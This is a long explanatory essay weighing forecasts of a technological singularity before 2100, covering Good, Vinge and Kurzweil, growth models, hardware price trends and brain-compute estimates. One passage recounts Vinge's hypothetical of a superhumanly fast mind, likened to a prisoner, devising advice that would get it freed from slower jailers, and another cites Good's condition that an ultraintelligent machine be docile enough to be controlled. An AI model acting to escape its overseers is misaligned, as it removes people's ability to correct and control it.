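# Computing speed and intelligence: the case for and against a technological singularity before 2100

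## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when machine-driven progress becomes so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer its results. In most versions of the idea, artificial intelligence (AI) drives the change as machines reach human ability, pass it, and then design better machines. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea, expects the singularity around 2045. A standing objection is that speed alone does not make computers more intelligent. Weighing that objection first requires knowing which prediction is meant, because writers have used "singularity" for quite different ones, and evidence for one may not support another.

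### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, who died in 1957. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam summarised the conversation in one sentence, without giving a date or a mechanism or mentioning intelligent machines. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, presents the words as von Neumann's own and finds in them the idea that progress is exponential, although Ulam wrote only that it was accelerating.

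Predictions about intelligent machines arose separately. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser also traces the statistician I. J. Good's famous 1965 argument back to 1959.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied the mechanism that Ulam's sentence lacks. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The usual term now is superintelligence, meaning a system that far surpasses the best people in nearly all intellectual work. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better successor. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion"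 would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage, including Good's claim that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil leaves off that condition.

The weakest point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine may still need a long time to do it, and the new machine may be only slightly better. If each improvement is smaller or slower than the last, progress can taper off. Good was also wrong about the date. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

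However, he expected that an ultraintelligent machine would need more than speed. In a passage in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he says that computers have a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, but concludes that the machine will probably still have to be "ultraparallel", meaning that it must carry out very many operations at once. Good also thought that designing one would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He guessed that the first one would include "vast artificial neural circuitry".

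Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, used the phrase "technological singularity" in a magazine article in 1983 and set out the full argument ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. For Vinge, the decisive event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which could come about in several ways. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might become superhuman by linking closely with computers, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge cited the von Neumann anecdote but thought it seemed to concern ordinary technical progress. He thought that without superhuman minds, the world would get a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

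Vinge added a claim about knowledge to Good's argument. When minds greater than ours drive progress, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully already felt an opaque wall across the future. He based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that in December 2026 still has four years left. He was also unusually specific about how the forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most people believe, hardware progress might level off before it matched the brain, because engineers could not automate the design work that each new generation demands. The world would then have some very powerful computers, but none that ever became aware.

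Kurzweil gave the broadest definition in 2005, describing the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributed this change to a "law of accelerating returns", under which biological evolution and then technology keep speeding up, with AI as one of several products. His *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for a future in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, merge with AI, and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. Kurzweil thus expects people to join the machines, whereas Good describes them being left behind and Vinge considers their physical extinction possible.

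Yudkowsky, on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted these writers into three schools. The accelerating-change school, which includes Kurzweil, extrapolates smooth curves. Vinge's "event horizon" school holds that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. The intelligence-explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, expects increases in intelligence to produce further increases. The modest versions of these ideas support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. The event-horizon school holds that the future would be unpredictable by then, and the intelligence-explosion school expects that researchers thinking at the speed of transistors would long since have made progress faster than the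 old trend. The conflict is real, although Yudkowsky's strong version of the event horizon, an "absolutely unpredictable" future, goes further than Vinge did, since Vinge spent the last part of his paper reasoning about what superhuman minds would be like.

### Four claims in one word

Sorting by school still leaves several predictions bundled together. It is easier to judge them one at a time:

- Parity: machines match people across intellectual work.
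- Superintelligence: machines far surpass the best people in nearly all of it.
- Intelligence explosion: AI progress accelerates markedly because AI systems build better AI systems.
- Infinity: growth reaches a mathematical infinity at a finite date.

These developments are less closely linked than they appear. Vinge had little doubt that anyone who could build a machine as intelligent as a person could soon build a more intelligent one, but that is a further prediction and needs its own support. An intelligence explosion could begin before machines match people in every field, since machines that excel at AI research but are mediocre at most other things might be enough to start one. People could also develop superintelligence slowly through their own work, without an intelligence explosion.

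Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away, which means roughly 2046 to 2056. In the same paper he called a technological singularity improbable, chiefly because being good at a task differs from being good at improving oneself. He suggested that people might have to "painfully" program much of the superhuman machine themselves. The two views are consistent, because even a well-founded forecast of superhuman machines by mid-century does not imply an intelligence explosion.

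In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way, but described the transition as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. His claim could simply describe the present if "singularity" means a long period of rapid change, as it does for Kurzweil, but it is far bolder if the word refers to Vinge's superhuman minds.

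### Four kinds of growth

Much of the argument depends on the type of growth involved, and people use "exponential" loosely for anything fast. Suppose a quantity starts at 1. Under linear growth, it gains the same amount every year. Under exponential growth, it multiplies by the same factor every year, so its percentage growth stays constant. Under super-exponential growth, its percentage growth keeps rising; in the table below, the quantity doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third, and so on. Singular growth is the extreme case, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table's example of singular growth is 5/(5 − t), where t is the number of years since the start.

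| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | no finite value |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 | none |

The singular column has the lowest value of the four for most of the five years, and it catches up with the straight line only after four. But each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two and a half years, the second a year and a quarter, and the third about seven and a half months, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. The quantity reaches 50 after 4.9 years and 500 after 4.99. The super-exponential column, by contrast, has a finite value at every date. Early data can therefore be a poor guide to the kind of growth under way, and a rising growth rate does not by itself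 imply a date at which anything becomes infinite.

Even ordinary exponential growth surprises people. Kurzweil gives the example of a lake owner who goes on holiday for a few weeks when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water. The pads double seven times, multiplying 128-fold, and he returns to find the lake covered. Kurzweil also argues that information technology shows "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. This is faster than ordinary exponential growth, but it also stays finite at any given time.

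Kurzweil does not claim infinity, although the word "singularity" suggests it. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined and near which its values can exceed any limit, as with 1/x at x = 0. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, which answered a critical essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) said that he meant a comparison with the event horizon of a black hole instead, the boundary from inside which light cannot escape. Densities at the horizon are finite, but an outside observer has great difficulty seeing past it. Kurzweil says this is difficult but not impossible, because the radiation that a black hole gives off at its horizon may carry information about events inside. He adds that people can also use their intelligence to infer what lies behind the horizon, and he thinks they can reason about life after the singularity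 in the same way. In 2024 Kurzweil again called the term a metaphor and wrote that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

Kurzweil's *Epilogue* (2005) estimates that the universe's capacity to support intelligence is limited to about 10^90 calculations per second. It also speculates that a civilisation able to create and colonise other universes could eventually exceed any given finite level. This speculation concerns the far future and has no bearing on this century.

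A smooth exponential never reaches infinity, and no point on it is special. Kurzweil concedes that the curve looks the same everywhere. In his example, the early internet's growth from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 interested a few thousand scientists, while its growth from 10 million to 80 million, ten years later, changed ordinary life. On a logarithmic plot, the two periods look identical. Dating a singularity on such a curve therefore requires a criterion from outside it, some level at which the consequences for people change in kind.

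Walsh also argues that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. A score that runs 10, 100, 1,000 grows exponentially, but its logarithm, which runs 1, 2, 3, grows linearly. Saying that AI progress is accelerating therefore means little unless someone specifies what is accelerating, such as the amount of skilled work a system can do, and why it matters.

An intelligence explosion requires the percentage rate of improvement in AI to rise once machines do the research. If human researchers had been doubling the ability of AI systems every year, and machines took over and also doubled it every year, growth would be exponential but its percentage rate would be unchanged. Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. Physical limits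 could eventually stop this process, but he expects it to produce superintelligence first.

### Compute, algorithms and the place of speed

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, which engineers count in operations or operations per second. Price-performance is how much compute a fixed sum of money buys. It doubles when a chip of the same price does twice the work, or when the price of the same chip halves.

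An algorithm is the step-by-step method that a computer follows. To find one name in an alphabetical list of a million, a simple algorithm reads the entries in order and may have to check all of them. A better one checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. It needs about twenty checks, an improvement of up to fifty thousand times on the same hardware.

Present AI systems use compute for training and inference. Training produces a model by working through a very large number of examples and adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Extra compute in training can yield a more capable model, while extra compute in inference can let the same model work longer on a problem or let its owner run more copies of it.

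Cheap computing lets people run more operations per second, but it gets work done faster only if the work can be divided up. A thousand ordinary chips side by side perform a thousand times as many operations per second as one of them, but they won't finish a chain of steps any sooner if each step depends on the result of the last.

The writers who made the singularity famous rely on hardware to different degrees. Vinge said his forecast rested largely on it. Kurzweil makes the growth of computing power central, but adds that brain size and computer capacity are "enabling factors" and that neither alone determines intelligence. Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that better software alone could drive from one that also needs AI to improve chip technology and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. In a software-driven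 intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, so the hardware trend could help start the explosion but would then contribute little to the acceleration.

The claims in dispute are parity, superintelligence and an intelligence explosion, and none of these authors forecasts infinity for this century. Each disputed claim raises the questions of whether it could come true before 2100 and how much of the case for it would still hold if computers stopped getting faster.

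## Kurzweil's forecast from the falling price of computing

Kurzweil got his dates by estimating when a fixed sum of money would buy more calculations per second than a human brain performs. To do this, he extended the historical trend in how much computing that sum buys. Two more decades of data now show how well the trend held, and neuroscientists have given some idea of how reliable the estimate for the brain is.

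### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps people build the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on the old ones. Cheaper computing also attracts more investment, which speeds progress further. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. Nobody can measure a year of progress, so that estimate is nearly untestable. Claims about computing are easier to test, because anyone can count operations and look up prices.

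Exponential growth usually reaches a limit, as it does when rabbits colonize a new habitat. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, whose progress follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its limits. He argues that a new technology then takes over and the overall trend continues. His main example is Moore's law. Around 1965, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and a decade later he lengthened the period to two years. By Kurzweil's count, integrated circuits were the fifth computing technology, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

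Kurzweil's evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which plots how many instructions per second each performed per $1,000, in constant dollars. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would look like a straight line, but the points curve upwards. He estimates that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001.

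A chain of S-curves produces a smooth exponential only if each new technology is ready when the old one flattens and raises the ceiling enough. This happened four times in computing, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. An online review, *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, objects that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his examples and never mentions the many technologies that broke his law. This objection weakens his claim to a general law of technology more than it weakens his forecast for computing, which needs only the computing trend to continue.

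### The equations

Kurzweil set out a small mathematical model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost, which amounts to price-performance. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. The other letters below are constants. The model starts with two assumptions:

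- V = aW. The computing power that a dollar buys is proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil calls this conservative, because independent inventions tend to multiply one another's effects.
- dW/dt = bV. Knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power, so computers twice as powerful add to knowledge twice as fast.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows like money at compound interest. The solution is W = W0·e^(abt), where W0 is the starting amount of knowledge and e is about 2.718. V is proportional to W, so it grows exponentially at the same rate.

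That would make the graph a straight line, but Kurzweil's points follow a curve. He therefore added N, the money people spend on computing, and assumed that it also grows exponentially, so N = c·e^(gt). Knowledge then grows in proportion to total computing, which is spending times power per dollar, so dW/dt = bNV. The solution is W = W0·exp((abc/g)·e^(gt)), where exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The exponent itself grows exponentially, which is the double exponential growth that Kurzweil claims.

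In this model, the percentage growth rate of price-performance is ab times N, so each doubling of spending should halve the time that price-performance takes to double. If price-performance doubles every year at first and spending doubles every ten years, price-performance would be doubling every six months after one decade and every three months after two.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay reached the same conclusion, but the formula printed there does not support it. The exponent simplifies to a multiple of t squared, so the growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution.

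The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which is a strong one. It leaves out researchers, factories and experiments, and it implies that discoveries never get harder to make. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, W would eventually grow as the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential. If it grew at a rate proportional to the square of W, the model would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil derives this last result in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* and rejects it, because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the data fit a double exponential. The equations therefore give a reason why the trend might continue, but the evidence for the trend itself comes from the graph.

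Kurzweil also fitted a curve to his data on twentieth-century machines. It gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys as 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). The formula yields about one calculation a day for 1900, about 2.5 billion a second for 2000, and about 10^16 a second for 2023.

### How he reached 2029 and 2045

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His fitted curve reaches that level for $1,000 around 2023, although elsewhere in the essay he says personal computers would reach it by around 2020. Kurzweil (2005) lowered the figure to 10^16 in *A singularity q + a* and again gave 2020 as the date.

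Kurzweil set a later date for human-level AI because he did not think hardware was enough. He expected scientists to have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and engineers to turn them into software that matches human intelligence by the end of that decade. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he corrects the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's account of his dates, saying he expects the hardware by 2020, the software by around 2030, and a singularity in perhaps 2040 or 2050. The 2029 date is therefore mainly a forecast about software. His milestone is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person.

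Kurzweil derives the date 2045 almost entirely from hardware. The research project AI Impacts reconstructed the derivation from his book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 calculations per second each make 10^26 for the whole species. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy at least 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add 10^26, matching all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10^26, and a trillion dollars would buy a billion times that. Kurzweil defines the singularity by this comparison, writing that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

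The billion in this definition is thus the number of thousand-dollar purchases in the world's computing budget. AI Impacts points out that there is no obvious reason for human life to change beyond recognition at that level. If computing capacity is what matters, the early 2030s look disruptive enough, since a single year's production would then equal humanity's entire brainpower. AI Impacts also notes a smaller flaw in the calculation, which counts the machines built in one year instead of all those in use. Kurzweil's dates are also slightly inconsistent. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he expects $1,000 to buy one human race's worth of computing around 2049, four years after the singularity that this price is supposed to mark.

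Kurzweil's inputs have changed more than his conclusions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the computer that would match a brain in 2019 cost $4,000. His estimate of the brain's computing power halved between 2001 and 2005, then rose again to 2 × 10^16 in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), which also moved the date when $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains to 2055. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he cut the brain estimate to 10^14. He still expects the singularity in 2045, but his test for it is now easier to meet, since he predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by then. Even if everyone did so, the total would be millions of times present human intelligence, which is hundreds of times smaller than the billionfold increase he originally forecast.

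### How much a brain computes

Kurzweil made a simple estimate of the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By 2005 he thought that 10^16 would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, but that a more detailed simulation, covering the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection, would take about 10^19.

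Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, surveyed the evidence on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He counted floating-point operations, which are additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions of two numbers. He estimated that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. He thought a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, far below the 200 calculations per second that Kurzweil allowed for each connection. Multiplying these figures gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals crossing synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, a range he thought plausibly covers learning as well.

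Another approach starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, functions to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, energy or the number of cells or synapses, so scaling up gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. However, the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output need far more computing, and Carlsmith found that scaling them up in the same way gives 10^16 to 10^20. He was very unsure of this range, since the networks may use many more operations than the job requires.

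Carlsmith also considered two less direct methods. One sets an upper bound using the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The other infers capacity from how much information brain cells pass to each other. Overall, he judged that 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance at any task, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 are needed.

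These are estimates of how much computing would be enough. Carlsmith doubts that "equivalent to the brain" has a single clear meaning, and compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Someone could calculate a number of bricks that would certainly span the same river, but a cleverer design might use far fewer.

### Why a wide range barely moves the date

The low end of Moravec's method and Carlsmith's outer figure differ by a factor of a billion. Such uncertainty did not worry Kurzweil much, because under steady doubling even a large error shifts the date only a little. If matching the brain takes ten times more computing than he thought, making up the shortfall takes about 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years if price-performance doubles every year. The table shows how the delay depends on the doubling time.

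| Doubling time | Error of 10 times | Error of 10,000 times | Error of a billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 years | 13 years | 30 years |
| 16 months | 4.4 years | 18 years | 40 years |
| 3 years | 10 years | 40 years | 90 years |

Kurzweil's argument is good if computing power per dollar doubles every year, because cheap hardware would then match the brain this century on almost any estimate. If doubling takes three years, the estimated dates span most of a century and the argument is much weaker.

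In either case, the argument supports only the forecast of when enough hardware will exist. If the software is missing, even an exact figure for the brain's capacity would not help predict when someone will write it. Carlsmith raises a more specific problem for machine learning. His figures are for the compute needed to run a system as capable as the brain, but developers must first train it, which means running it an enormous number of times. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go, played about 5 million games in training. Operations per second are also an incomplete measure of hardware, because chips need memory and fast access to it.

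Kurzweil agrees with the objection that faster computers do not become intelligent by themselves, so it does not refute him. In 2001 he wrote that the hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and that matching the computing capacity of whole nations of brains would not automatically produce human ability. He repeated this in his 2005 book and in Scientific American, where he added that the software was more important. He differs from his critics in expecting the software to arrive on time, largely through copying the brain's methods. AI Impacts found that he argued for rapid progress toward this software without comparing its pace with the hardware schedule. He does not mention software in the billionfold calculation behind his 2045 date.

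### What happened to the price

Computing became much cheaper after 2005, but more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. He reported in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out. That is about thirteen and a half doublings in eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is the rate he now gives. His 2005 rate of one doubling a year would have produced a 260,000-fold gain. Doubling also did not speed up as his fitted curve implied it would. On that curve, the doubling time falls from about fourteen and a half months in 2000 to eleven months in 2023.

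In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil says that a dollar buys half a trillion calculations per second. At that rate, $1,000 buys 5 × 10^14, a twentieth of the 10^16 he had expected by 2020. Correcting for inflation since 2005 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two. His hardware forecast is therefore right only if the estimate of the brain's computing speed is lowered too. If the brain performs 10^14 calculations per second, $1,000 buys the equivalent of five brains. This lower estimate is defensible, since Carlsmith's best guess is also below 10^16 and Kurzweil noted in 2005 that some estimates were a hundred times lower than his own.

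The pace slowed partly because Moore's law weakened. In the twentieth century, shrinking transistors meant that each generation of chips could hold more of them and that they switched faster. Clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes per second, have risen little since the mid-2000s, and each further reduction in transistor size takes longer and costs more. Three-dimensional logic has not replaced the flat chip in the way Kurzweil expected. Today's AI still runs on silicon integrated circuits, which get much of their speed from performing many simple operations at once. Kurzweil did foresee this change, predicting in Edge's *The Singularity* that computers would be massively parallel in fifteen or twenty years.

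Any measured trend in computing per dollar is rough, because chip prices depend on the seller's profit margin as well as on engineering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists the Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, at $12,000 and its 2022 successor, the H100, at $25,000. The H100 does a little over three times as much work, so compute per dollar rose by only about half. Epoch AI's figures for early 2024 include a rival chip, AMD's MI300X, which does 1.3 times the work of an H100 for $12,500, or 2.6 times as much per dollar. Buyers in 2023 were competing for scarce Nvidia chips.

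### Cheaper computing and bigger budgets

Total computing capacity has grown much faster than price-performance. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI compute, which includes chips sold earlier, tripled in 2025.

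Kurzweil forecast how much computing $1,000 would buy, whereas Epoch AI measures how much the whole world buys, so its doubling every nine months doesn't prove him right, even though it is faster than his yearly doubling. In his model, computing per dollar is V, the amount spent is N, and the world's total is N times V. The surge of 2023 came mostly from growth in N. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100-class chips in the first quarter of that year and 422,000 in the last, and its table keeps the price at $25,000 throughout.

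In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They found that performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power use each doubled every year. Performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year and cost twofold, so compute per dollar improved by about 26 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles every three years. Larger budgets accounted for three of every four doublings in performance. The three-year doubling time is longer than Kurzweil's sixteen months partly because he tracks the best bargain available at each date, while Pilz and colleagues cover entire installations that their owners bought for reasons other than low price.

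The comparison also tests the model's second level of growth. If more spending makes price-performance improve faster, the recent surge in spending on AI chips should have shortened the doubling time considerably. Neither data set shows this. So far the money has mainly bought more chips, though some of the benefit may come later, since new chips take years to develop.

Organizations that can spend more than $1,000 can also get brain-scale hardware sooner. On Carlsmith's figures, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10^17 operations per second by 2020, forty times Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for the brain, and cost around $1 billion. That is about 4 × 10^11 operations per second for each $1,000. Governments and large companies have therefore had access to brain-scale hardware for years, and a laboratory trying to build human-level AI need not wait for the price to fall to $1,000.

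The size of the economy limits spending on computing, though not improvements in transistor design. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and required 300 megawatts of power. If Pilz and colleagues' trends continued for ten years, the leading machine of 2035 would cost about $7 trillion and draw roughly 300 gigawatts. Spending is still rising fast. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But in June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies in that position must borrow, raise money from investors or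 slow their spending.

If spending levelled off at the trillion dollars a year that Kurzweil assumed, compute would grow only as fast as it became cheaper. In 2024, $1,000 bought 5 × 10^14 calculations per second, a figure that must double about 37 more times to reach the 10^26 he forecast for 2045. That would happen around 2074 if it doubled every sixteen months, or in the 2130s if it doubled every three years.

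## What faster thinking does and does not add

Cheaper hardware lets people run a program faster, run more copies of it, or both. These gains can lead to a singularity only if they make machines more capable. Walsh, who expects superhuman machines but no runaway growth, doubts that speed alone can do that.

### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh's 2016 paper gives six arguments against a singularity, including one about speed that he calls the "fast thinking dog" argument. He accepts that silicon is much faster than brain tissue and that Moore's law has widened the gap, but argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that raw computing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. Pinker compared the singularity to domed cities and jet-pack commuting, which people imagined when he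 was a child but never got.

Walsh adapted the dog from Vinge's 1993 paper, but Vinge used it for a different purpose, to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a profoundly different kind of mind. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight, then remarked that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" before the speed-up might be different, a qualification that Walsh leaves out. Vinge also thought that weak superhumanity could be dangerous by itself. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Each week for the jailers would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with advice that would set him free.

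The argument is strongest for a program that never changes. If the program needs N steps to answer a question, a computer that performs s steps per second finishes in N/s seconds, and one k times faster finishes in N/(ks) seconds. Both give the same answer, with the same mistakes. In an example from Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast*, a supercomputer and a pocket calculator try to solve x + 2 = 5 by trial and error. The calculator counts up from 0 and succeeds on its fourth try. The supercomputer tests only negative numbers, so it never finds the answer, however fast it runs.

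Getting the same answer sooner can still matter a great deal. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) gives the example of the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognize live speech but could do so if it ran faster. Many programs also have a time limit. A chess program with three minutes for each move looks as far ahead as it can in that time, so on a faster computer it looks further and may choose a better move. The slower computer would eventually have found the same move, but not within three minutes.

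Real dogs learn, so they are not fixed programs. Yampolskiy objects that nobody has run the experiment Walsh describes. A dog's brain is a neural network similar to a person's, and he thinks a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. He cites animals that have learned some sign language and basic arithmetic, and people who function almost normally with most of their brain missing. He concludes that the argument is speculation until someone can simulate a dog accurately.

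He is right that Walsh relies on intuition, but his own evidence is weak. A person with little brain tissue still has a human brain, and extra speed would not give a dog more memory or a capacity for language. The dog might keep learning for a thousand years, or it might stop improving after five.

### Whether speed counts as intelligence

Yampolskiy also points out that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster mind would get a higher IQ. This is true, but it may be a reason to distrust the tests. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker says that computers have had very high scores on parts of IQ tests since the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, but that ability didn't help cure cancer.

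Definitions of intelligence differ on whether speed matters. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adopts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Speed can contribute to intelligence in this sense because many goals involve deadlines or competitors.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a stricter definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. By his definition, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its starting knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength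 at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. Efficiency can also be measured in compute. A system that needs a hundred times more compute to learn the same skill is then less intelligent, however fast its chips are.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. He can therefore distinguish a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors, which let them design the next processors in less time. Either explosion could happen without the other, since machines might double in speed many times without having better ideas, or improve their ideas while running at a constant speed.

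The boundary between speed and intelligence is less clear in extreme cases. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. It would work about 160 million times faster than the whole project. Chalmers thinks it would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, even if its algorithms were no better than people's. He suggests distinguishing faster processing from better algorithms and treating the choice of which to call intelligence as a matter of convention. This seems sensible, since the being's effect on the world would be the same under either convention.

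### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on these forms, a speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and is best at tasks that can run in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond people in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* adds that this third form must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

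Adding more minds does not always help as much as speeding one up. In the reading guide's example, someone who works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately may be only a little quicker than one. Groups also spend time communicating, but they can combine different knowledge and approaches that a single fast mind may lack.

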